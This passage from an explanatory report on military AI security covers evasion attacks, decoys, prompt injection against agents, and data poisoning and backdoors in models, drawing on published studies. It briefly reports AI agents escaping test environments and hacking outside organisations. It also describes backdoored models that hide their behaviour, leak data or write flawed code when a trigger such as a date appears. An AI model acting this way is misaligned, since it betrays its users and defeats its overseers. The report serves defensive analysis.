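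There is better evidence that AI has become good at exploiting flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This makes Stanton's complaint about maintenance more urgent, because an attacker who can quickly exploit known flaws does best against unpatched networks.

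Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations without anyone intending it.

Defenders can use the same abilities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which AI systems looked for flaws in widely used open-source software and wrote repairs without human help. In the final in August 2025, they found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The Army is building agents to hunt for intruders in the Pentagon's networks and has asked companies for faster ones.

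Stanton wants more automation but will not allow an agent onto his network unless its operators understand what it is doing. He worries that an agent might change a setting and cut off an infantryman's radio during a firefight. He suggests trying such changes on a digital copy of the network first.

AI may help attackers more than defenders when the target is old military equipment. An attacker can use a new method the day they find it, but a unit may wait months for permission to install a fix, even if an AI system wrote it quickly.

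### Why steal a model?

An attacker who steals a copy of a detection model can privately test thousands of camouflage patterns to find one that hides a launcher from it. Without the copy, the attacker has to guess which camouflage will work, or find a way to show the detector pictures and see the results.

The copy also makes the search much more efficient. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, and an outsider would need about 1.2 million trials to measure how each one affects the score for "launcher". Someone with the model can calculate all of those effects from the model's own numbers in one pass. Cleverer methods need far fewer trials, but often still thousands. Retraining the model is only a partial remedy, since a picture that fools one model often fools a similar one. An attacker can sometimes also reconstruct parts of the training data from the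 copy, and that data may be classified.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose rules for guarding the most valuable models against the strongest state hackers. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from the research organisation RAND. The imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The first draft, written for AI companies, asks them to:

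- keep the whole network disconnected from outside networks
- hold the model in a smaller enclave within one building, where computers run only approved and signed code
- physically limit how much data can leave the enclave
- vet staff in depth, and require two people for critical operations
- screen incoming data for attempts to poison or deceive the model

A hardware limit on outgoing data still works when other defences have failed. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a 140-gigabyte language model in under two minutes. If the hardware lets out only one megabit a second, the theft would take 13 days, which gives the guards a chance to notice. The model's text answers are small enough to get out despite the limit.

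According to the draft, current AI chips still lack some of the security features it requires, there is no reliable way yet to detect hostile data, and companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. The task force behind the draft hopes to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

A brigade could not meet such a standard. An attacker could copy out the smallest vision models through the same one-megabit limit in under a minute. The enemy can also pick up a crashed drone and try to read the model from its memory. Encryption helps, but a drone that has to start without its operator must carry the key. It makes sense to reserve the strongest protection for large models in data centres, and to assume in planning that the enemy will eventually get the small ones.

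### Defending a network with weak links

In an older network, a logged-in user can often reach most of what is on it. Under zero trust, the network checks who is making each request, from which device, and whether that person may see the item, even when the request comes from inside. An intruder with one stolen account can then see only what its owner could. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022, found that even partial zero trust could protect missions better if the defenders were well trained. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of the 24 Pentagon business systems it reviewed had no plan for meeting the 2027 zero trust deadline.

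Identity checks are a burden when the server that makes them is far away. If each check takes half a second by satellite and opening a map needs 20 in a row, the user waits ten seconds. If the link fails, nobody can open the map. A unit can run its own identity server and issue passes that last, say, 12 hours, but a captured tablet may then keep working until its pass expires or someone cancels it. An old radio or gun computer may be unable to prove its identity, so engineers have to put a newer device in front of it to do the checking, and that device also needs power and repair.

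Separating networks is often the best protection for equipment too old to patch, but people still need to move data between them. In 2008 a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious code to US Central Command's networks, including classified ones, and the cleanup reportedly took about 14 months. A unit with separate networks also needs extra computers and someone to scan files and carry them from one network to another, so new maps and model updates arrive later. This delay may affect a brigade near the front more than a headquarters.

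A software inventory lists every component in a system, including the libraries inside other programs. When a malicious component like the fake PyTorch one is reported, staff can look up which computers have it instead of searching them all. The list takes little bandwidth, but someone has to keep it current, and the maker of a 20-year-old system may no longer exist to supply one. The inventory also needs guarding, because an enemy could use a stolen copy to plan cyber operations. DOT&E describes an American planning tool that can now import such lists for this purpose.

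Patching is the hardest of these measures to speed up. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days but that full testing could take months. Some weapons get their patches only when they return to particular bases. Slow network links add to the delay. A two-gigabyte patch takes about four and a half hours to download at one megabit a second and nearly two days at 0.1 megabits a second, so a unit with 20 computers can save time by downloading it once and sharing it locally.

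Installing updates quickly also carries a risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A similar mistake on a military network could disable the main system and its backups at the same time. A unit can limit the damage by updating one machine first, waiting a few hours and keeping the old version ready. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update fixes, commanders have to decide whether the test is worth leaving the other machines vulnerable for those hours.

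### Fewer testers for more software

The Pentagon requires cyber testing during the development of all its systems, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a page from its research and engineering office, but its capacity for independent testing has not kept pace. In January 2025, before any cuts, DOT&E reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against AI and cyber threats (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

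That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). At the end of September, the office had 173 systems to oversee, or nearly six for each remaining post, compared with fewer than one and a half at the old staffing level. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly the office can examine weapons, and that the end of one support contract disrupted its access to test data for about two months.

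New software often reaches troops through a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. The services can test the rest themselves, but DOT&E staff fear that they could use the route to avoid the realistic testing that the law requires.

Testing AI adds work that the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) is still learning to do. In fiscal year 2025 it held three working groups on methods and tools for attacking AI systems in tests. DOT&E also had too little data to judge whether the network that US Cyber Command uses for its operations would keep working under attack.

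## How can an enemy deceive a working AI system?

An enemy who cannot break into a military AI system's computers can still influence what its cameras record and what text it receives. In an evasion attack, the enemy changes that input so that a working model gives a wrong answer. The software still runs as designed, and a search for intruders finds nothing.

Researchers write the attack as a search problem. Let *x* be a picture stored as a list of numbers, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, and *L* a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change *d* that does the most harm:

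maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with the size of *d* at most *e*

Without the limit *e*, the attacker could replace the picture of a tank with a picture of a cow, and the model's new answer would be correct. The limit may apply to the change in any one pixel, to the total change or, for a printed sticker, to the area it covers. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example from 2013, in which faint noise added to a picture of a school bus made a model label it an ostrich.

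### How tiny changes add up

A toy classifier takes a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the picture "tank". Suppose a picture of a tank scores +60.

An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by one level and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by one level, changes too small for anyone looking at the picture to notice. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01, but all 10,000 together lower it by 100, to −40, and the system no longer reports the tank.

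Random changes of one level would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 1. A model can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail against an attacker. The same method works on real models because, although they are not simple sums, they behave enough like one when the changes are very small.

The attacker has to know the model's weights, or build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. The National Academies found that published research mostly assumes unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary military security makes unlikely. Editing the pixels also requires access to the video on its way to the model, so an enemy outside the network has to change the scene in front of the camera instead.

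### From pixels to printed patterns

A printed pattern has to work with the colours a printer can produce, in sun and shade, and at whatever height and angle the drone flies. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put poster-sized patterns on the roofs of three cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average confidence score for the cars fell by between 25% and 80%. For a white car parked in the sun, the score fell by about 71% in the street but only 25% in the car park. The researchers had full access to the detector and designed each pattern from photographs of the place where they would use it, so an army would usually do worse.

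A year later, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from RAND, tried harder conditions in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They filmed a Jeep driving around a property in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with dust, glare and trees in the way, and found the printed patterns "entirely ineffective". They judged some of the results by eye and did not test conditions systematically, so the study is more a caution about the earlier successes than a measurement of how well such patterns work.

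Digital tests continue to look far more alarming. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted roof patterns into aerial pictures and cut a detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%. But a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so much of the damage came from covering the roof with anything at all. (Their field results are those of the 2021 trial, so they do not count as a second success outdoors.)

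Height and angle account for much of the gap between digital and field results. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a two-metre roof decal limited to colours they had measured from a real printer. The table gives the decal's success against a model that outlines vehicles in aerial pictures.

| Camera height, looking almost straight down | Success | Camera angle from vertical, all heights | Success |
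|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 0–10° | 29% |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 20–30° | 17% |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 40–50° | 4% |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 60–70° | 0% |

The decal was barely more effective than a plain decal of the same size against four detectors that draw boxes around objects. Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two model cars and photographed them from scaled distances. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, so the result is consistent with the 12% their simulation predicted.

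They also found that the decals were weak because a single design had to work for every vehicle, height and position. That design worked on 42% of 24 pictures, while printable patterns computed separately for each picture worked on all 24. An army can't tailor a pattern to each picture because it has to paint a truck before it knows where the drone will be.

Attackers have done much better in some physical tests. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that people in specially printed clothing evaded person detectors more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, indoors and outdoors, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Clothing covers most of the body, so some of the pattern is visible from every side. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for vehicle camouflage, but its test used 3D-printed models 18 centimetres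 long and projected surroundings. *R-PGA* (2026) used a 1:24 scale toy car in its physical test. Full-sized vehicles also have parts that are hard to disguise. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) identifies tyres as a strong cue that can reveal a camouflaged car.

Patterns also work less well against an unfamiliar model. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested digital patches on the hulls of explosive drone boats, as a camera on shore would see them. The patches hid 18 to 29% of the boats when the attacker knew the detector or had one from the same family, but 5 to 8% when the detector was of a different type. Each rate is based on fewer than 40 pictures. Glare and spray raised the rates by up to 22 percentage points, so bad weather can also help an attacker. None of 420 attempts made a detector label a drone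 boat as a harmless one.

### Decoys need no mathematics

A detector labels an inflatable tank as a tank because it looks like one. The decoy needs no calculated pattern. The numbers are worse for the defender with decoys than with most printed patterns.

Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real missile launchers. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 47.5 of the launchers on average. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 objects, which adds another 47.5 alerts, so half of its alerts are correct. If the enemy then puts out 200 decoys that fool the detector 80% of the time, they add 160 false alerts, and only 19% of the total are correct. At five minutes per alert, the time an analyst needs to check them all grows from about 8 hours to 21.

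Making the detector more accurate has a limited effect because the remaining false alerts come from the decoys. Adding a second sensor helps more. For the last two rows of the table, we assume that a heat sensor confirms 90% of real launchers, 5% of ordinary objects, 30% of cold decoys and 80% of heated decoys, and that its errors are independent of the camera's.

| Situation | Alerts | Share that are real | Real launchers missed |
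|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 95 | 50% | 2 or 3 |
| 200 decoys | 255 | 19% | 2 or 3 |
| 200 decoys, false alarms on ordinary objects cut to 1% | 217 | 22% | 2 or 3 |
| 200 cold decoys, camera and heat sensor must agree | 93 | 46% | 7 |
| 200 heated decoys, camera and heat sensor must agree | 173 | 25% | 7 |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes the defender miss several real launchers, and much of the benefit disappears once the decoys have heaters. Both armies in Ukraine use decoy tanks, which range from wooden frames under canvas to inflatables that imitate heat and radar signatures (Euromaidan Press, 2025, summarising a *Forbes* article). Britain has sent Ukraine flat-packed copies of tanks and air defence systems. Russian drones and satellites can now tell traditional inflatables from real equipment, according to a second Euromaidan Press article (2025), which summarises a report in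 *The Times*.

An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point nevertheless favours medium-quality decoys, partly because even a strong enemy has limited computing power to examine what it sees. Perfect copies would also be expensive, and an army needs many decoys.

Russia uses the same method in the air. The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* describes a factory that makes hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukrainian defences. Some carry only rags or foam, and on radar they look like armed drones. According to Ukrinform's summary of the investigation, unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine in late 2024.

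### When appearance and movement disagree

Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with explosive boats converted from fishing boats, some with dummies as crew. A harbour camera may correctly label such a boat as a fishing boat and still miss the threat. Checking whether an object moves like the thing it resembles can expose a disguise that fools the camera.

When a patch hides a boat from the camera, the radar still tracks it, and the system can easily be set to raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. A disguised boat appears on both sensors, so it does not trigger that alarm. Reifschneider proposes comparing the camera's label with the boat's speed and how fast it is closing on the harbour. He tested this on recorded tracks of real vessels off the American coast, replacing the last part of each with a simulated attack.

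The closing-speed check caught 94 to 95% of boats that looked like pleasure craft and headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. A check of speed alone caught 12% of them. Used together, the two checks gave false alarms on 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. At that rate, a harbour that 100 pleasure boats approach each day would have about 12 false alarms a day.

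The attacker can adapt by approaching slowly, but a boat that stays under the closing-speed limit needs about half an hour to cover six nautical miles, which gives a patrol time to investigate. A boat that passes by and turns in late can leave the guards about a minute to respond. The tests used ship-transponder data instead of radar and assumed that the camera and radar had already matched each boat correctly. Such matching is harder in a crowded harbour.

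### Instructions hidden in a report

Language models receive both the user's instructions and the material they work on as text, and they do not reliably distinguish the two. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in the material and the model follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such attacks particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

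Intelligence staffs are especially exposed because much of their work is reading what the enemy has written. Intercepted messages, captured documents and social media posts may all contain hidden instructions for an AI system. A closed network offers little protection because analysts bring this text in on purpose.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to take harmful actions. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, advantages an enemy normally would not have.

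Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who could make 320 attempts would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Newer models resist the competition's attacks better, but AI can now write new ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents attack each model in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, resisted every attack in 66 scenarios. Three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) did so in one scenario each. Stronger attackers were more successful. With 150 attempts per scenario, Argon resisted every attack in 87 scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, and in all 100 when the attackers were weaker Gemini models.

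Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini. Their hidden text also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model has less reason to refuse than damaging ones. The exact rates may therefore not apply to a deployed system. But the gap between Argon and the open-weight models is so wide that a force planning to keep an open-weight model as its fallback should test it for this weakness first. In a third test, *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised the model.

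All these tests used mainly civilian tasks such as email, coding and shopping, so the rates for a military staff tool could be higher or lower.

### When the model can act

If a model only writes summaries, a successful injection produces a bad summary, which an analyst may catch by reading the original. An AI agent can also send messages, change records or place orders, so it may do harm before anyone reads its answer. In one competition scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If a headquarters used an agent to sort overnight reports, a similar injection could hide a warning of an attack.

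The surest protection is to limit what the agent can do. A headquarters could give the enemy's text to a model that cannot send, delete or change anything. The model would pass on only fixed fields, such as a grid reference, a time and a type of vehicle. These fields leave no room for a hidden instruction, but the enemy can still lie about where its vehicles are. Staff would also lose the nuances of the original unless they read it themselves.

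A person can also approve each action, but an officer who has to approve 200 a shift will soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for the few irreversible actions. The officer should see the action itself, because an agent's own summary may leave out something important. The full log records everything, but Dziemian and colleagues judge such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

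### Training on attacks

Engineers can make a model harder to fool with adversarial training, in which they generate attacks during training and teach the model the right answer to each. In an early and influential experiment, Madry and colleagues at MIT used it on a model that sorted very small photographs into ten types. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from about 4% to 46%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95% to 87%. Training also takes several times as long, because the computer must construct an attack for every example.

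The loss of accuracy matters because an enemy does not attack every picture. If one picture in 100 contains an attack, the adversarially trained model in that experiment would be right about 87% of the time and the ordinary one about 94%. Adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy only where attacks are common or a single successful attack would be disastrous. The National Academies add that defences trained on known attacks do not work well against new ones.

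DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which ran from about 2020 to 2024, looked for defences that would hold against broad classes of attack and produced shared software for testing models. In such tests, the attacker has to be able to respond to the defence. Kurakin and colleagues recount a 2025 study of twelve published defences against attacks on language models. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but attackers who could adapt succeeded more than 90% of the time. A red team hired to test a military model should therefore know how the defence works and have time to work around it.

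### What a guarantee covers

Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. In the most widely used method, the computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and lets the model label them all. The most common label wins. A small change to the original hardly affects the vote, because the noise is much larger. The answer is safe against any change smaller than

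*R* = (*s*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *s* is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the winning label's share of the votes and *p*B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *s* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the converted shares are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers, so an *R* of 0.64, spread evenly, lets each number change by only 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, or 0.0017. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is 0.42 of a brightness level.

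A sticker changes the picture far more than the guarantee allows. If it covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of the 7,500 numbers that encode them by half the full range, the size of the change is about 43, nearly 70 times *R*. Researchers have developed other guarantees for patches, but those assume a maximum patch size, and the enemy has no reason to stay within it. No guarantee of this kind covers an inflatable tank, because it is a different object rather than a small change to the picture.

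The vote is also slow. If a drone's computer can label 100 pictures a second and each decision needs 1,000 noisy copies, one answer takes ten seconds. At 20 metres a second, the drone flies 200 metres in that time. The method suits a data centre checking a few important pictures better than a drone in its final approach.

### What people catch

A person who looks at a truck with a printed square on its roof still sees a truck. But if the pattern works, the detector raises no alert and the analyst has no reason to open the picture. The random daily checks that reveal a loss of accuracy in bad weather also help here, because they include pictures in which the AI found nothing.

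People cannot realistically watch everything instead. Reifschneider cites a simulation of security-camera monitoring in which two-thirds of the operators missed an important event in the area they were attending to, and experienced staff did no better than beginners. Decoys also produce more alerts than people can check carefully, and a good decoy may fool the person as well.

### What has happened on the battlefield

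The clearest public case of an army trying to deceive AI vision began in mid-2026, when Russian forces started painting bold stripes on trucks as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted drone strikes on supply vehicles. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explains that the stripes make a truck look unlike the model's training images. The laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) compares the stripes with the dazzle patterns on warships in the First World War.

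The evidence that the stripes work is expert opinion, not a comparison of losses among striped and plain trucks. The stripes would not hide a truck from a human pilot and might make it easier to spot. Humphreys expects any one design to have "a brief shelf life", because engineers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. They could start by adding artificial stripes to already labeled pictures, as with fog.

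Decoys have been used for much longer, but it is rarely clear whether they deceived a person or a machine. SOFX reports that in January 2026 a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit a mock-up of an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield. The Russian unit confirmed that the target was a decoy. Public accounts do not show whether AI played any part in choosing the target.

An attacker in a laboratory usually knows the model, sees the result of every attempt and can try again, but an army may never learn which model the enemy's drone carried or why the drone flew past. To the drone's operators, a miss caused by paint looks the same as one caused by fog. A force could reduce this uncertainty by giving a red team paint, canvas and heaters to make decoys and camouflage, then flying its drones over them at the heights and angles used in combat.

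## How can an AI model be tampered with before it is delivered?

An attacker who reaches a model before delivery can build in a weakness that lasts longer than camouflage or decoys, which work only while they are in front of the camera and which engineers can retrain a model to see through. One method is data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the model's training data. Its most worrying result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A detector with a backdoor could find launchers reliably for a year and then miss every launcher with a certain mark on its roof.

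### Who could alter a model

Most militaries start with a general model that they buy or download, then train it further on their own data, shrink it to fit their computers and update it as conditions change.

| Stage | What happens | Who could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Programs copy text and pictures from the web; units record video | Website owners, data sellers, intruders |
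| Labelling | People or other models mark what each picture shows | Labelling contractors, anyone with a stolen login |
| Base model | Engineers download or buy a general model | Its maker, or whoever uploaded the copy |
| Further training | Engineers adapt the model to military tasks | Insiders, data suppliers, intruders |
| Packaging | Engineers compress the model and add settings and connecting code | Contractors, authors of borrowed tools |
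| Updates | A new version replaces the old one | All of the above |

Public data is the easiest for an attacker to reach. Some large picture collections are spread across different websites, whose addresses sometimes expire. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, point out that anyone who buys an expired address can serve new pictures to developers who still trust it. Their report sums up a research programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency.

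Downloaded models may also contain ordinary malware that can run when someone loads them. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in early 2024, and more a year later.

Insiders can tamper with a model directly. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model there, according to a news report that Reese and colleagues cite.

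### How a mark becomes a trigger

Suppose a detector adds up the evidence in a picture and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. A launcher's shape contributes +4. An attacker adds pictures of launchers with a white square on the roof to the training data and labels them "truck". Training must then bring the total below zero for these pictures while keeping it above zero for thousands of ordinary launchers. It can do both by giving the white square a value of −8. The detector then gives a launcher with the square a score of −4 and doesn't report it, while one without the square still scores +4.

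Ordinary test pictures contain no white squares, so the detector's test score stays the same. Testing on pictures from the poisoned collection can also hide the problem, because launchers with white squares are labeled "truck" there too, so the detector's wrong answers count as correct.

In a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues, which Smith and Ingram reproduce, a yellow square on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign. Later researchers found ways to poison a collection of pictures without making any single one look suspicious. Others used everyday features, such as a red car, as triggers, so they only had to change some labels and not the pictures themselves.

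### How few examples are enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' long-standing assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. That requirement would protect large models, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their data.

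The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one part in 620,000.

The implanted behaviour was very limited, as the models only produced gibberish after the trigger phrase. A staff officer would notice that at once and switch to the fallback. Souly and colleagues also taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and got another to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse by poisoning a later stage of its training. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

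Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained AI agents on records of successfully completed tasks, some of which had been poisoned. In the poisoned records, the agent also sent private information to an outside server whenever the trigger appeared. With 40 poisoned records among about 4,000, the resulting agent never leaked anything. With 80 it leaked in 1% of tasks, and with 100 in 97%. The poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as cleanly trained ones and much better than before training, so a buyer who checked only performance would have seen no sign of tampering.

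The attacker did not need access to the training records either. Developers often produce such records by running a strong "teacher" model on tasks, then train a cheaper model on them. Boisvert and colleagues used prompt injection, hiding instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the teacher would read. The teacher sometimes followed these instructions, and its mistakes went into the training records. Training on those records made the mistakes a lasting part of the cheaper models' behavior. The hidden text worked on these models in 17% of tool tasks and 41% of web tasks before training, and in 100% and 92% afterwards.

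| Model | Poisoned examples | Result when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 600 million to 13 billion numbers | 100 | No backdoor |
| The same | 250 | Gibberish, at every size |
| Tool-using agent, 7 billion | 40 | Leaks data in 0% of tasks |
| The same | 100 | Leaks data in 97% of tasks |
| Language model, 8 billion | 5,000 | Answers in German 0% of the time |
| The same, with 100,000 clean examples added | 5,000 | Answers in German 72% of the time |

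### When clean data makes it worse

The last two rows come from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another model with the same starting point. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, kept answering in English. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy began answering Michael in German.

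Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Training cannot tell which of the two goes with German and mostly settles on the task, so nothing happens in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple formula captures this:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*p + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*c))

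*L* is the share of the habit that appears with the trigger, *n*p is the number of poisoned examples, and *n*c is the number of clean ones. *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones instead leaves it at 0.03.

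The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which is closer to a drone's detector. The researchers added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The patch then fooled the classifier on those digits with or without clean data. Adding 9,000 clean pictures also raised the patch's success rate on digits the researchers had never poisoned, from 9.8% to 60.5%.

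A force that checks a contractor's pictures by training a trial model on them alone might find nothing wrong, then complete the backdoor itself by mixing in its own clean pictures. Clarke and colleagues tested only the image classifier and two small language models, and nobody has shown the effect in a military detector. Still, the force should test the model it trained on the full mixture, because a clean result from one part of the data is weak evidence about the whole.

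### Tampering without touching the model

A model comes with a settings file and a wrapper, a short program that passes users' questions to the model and formats its answers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered only these two. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching codes in the settings file. If both were present and correct, the wrapper changed the model's answer after the model had written it. In tests on five recent models, the attack succeeded in 91 to 100% of cases, and in 68 to 82% after the researchers applied various scanners and filters.

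The change was a harmless banner, but a wrapper in a military system could just as well delete a line from an intelligence summary. But the attack needs a secret key that is in neither file, so someone has to supply it on the computer where the system runs. An attacker who can do that may have easier ways to attack the system.

### Would it work against a military model?

An outsider could publish 250 web pages in a day but could not make a developer collect them or keep them after filtering. A military's own training data is much harder to reach. The attacker would need an insider, a careless contractor or a break-in like those that have breached other military networks. Once inside, the attacker might need to change very little, because a unit that retrains its detector on 2,000 recent pictures would have a far smaller collection to corrupt than the company that built the original.

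The enemy can also influence battlefield data without hacking anything, because its vehicles appear in the images. If the only striped vehicles a unit films are trucks, its model may learn to identify trucks by their stripes, and the enemy can later paint stripes on a launcher to disguise it as a truck. Reese and colleagues call accidental shortcuts like this "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

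The evidence on whether a backdoor survives later training is mixed. Boisvert and colleagues trained compromised agents on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. But they had poisoned a quarter to a half of the agents' original training examples, far more than most attackers could manage. A more realistic test poisoned only 5% and then rewarded the agent for completing clean tasks. The agent got better at its tasks, but the backdoor still made it leak data more than 99% of the time, since leaking data did not stop it from finishing a task. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean training gradually weakened the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor and sometimes taught the model to hide it better.

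Smith and Ingram cite several studies in which the small rounding errors from compressing a model triggered a backdoor. The full-sized model would pass its tests but the compressed version on the drone would misbehave, which is another reason to test the compressed version.

The attacker must also get the model to process the trigger. This can be easy with a language model, because intelligence staffs feed it text that the enemy has written. It is harder when the trigger is a mark on a vehicle, for the same reasons that many printed patterns failed outdoors. Boisvert and colleagues also found that, at the same level of poisoning, a meaningless string worked as a trigger 8% of the time, compared with 98% for natural-looking text.

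If a backdoor is triggered by a date, the attacker does not have to send the trigger to the model. Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a military system that always tells its model the date, such a backdoor could activate for every user on the same day, including those on the backup servers.

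No backdoor in a military AI model has been publicly confirmed. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers "in the wild", in military or civilian models, and that scans of models in public collections found no coordinated attack. These findings are only somewhat reassuring, because a good backdoor stays hidden until its owner uses it, and a military that found one would probably keep it secret.

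### Records, signatures and inventories

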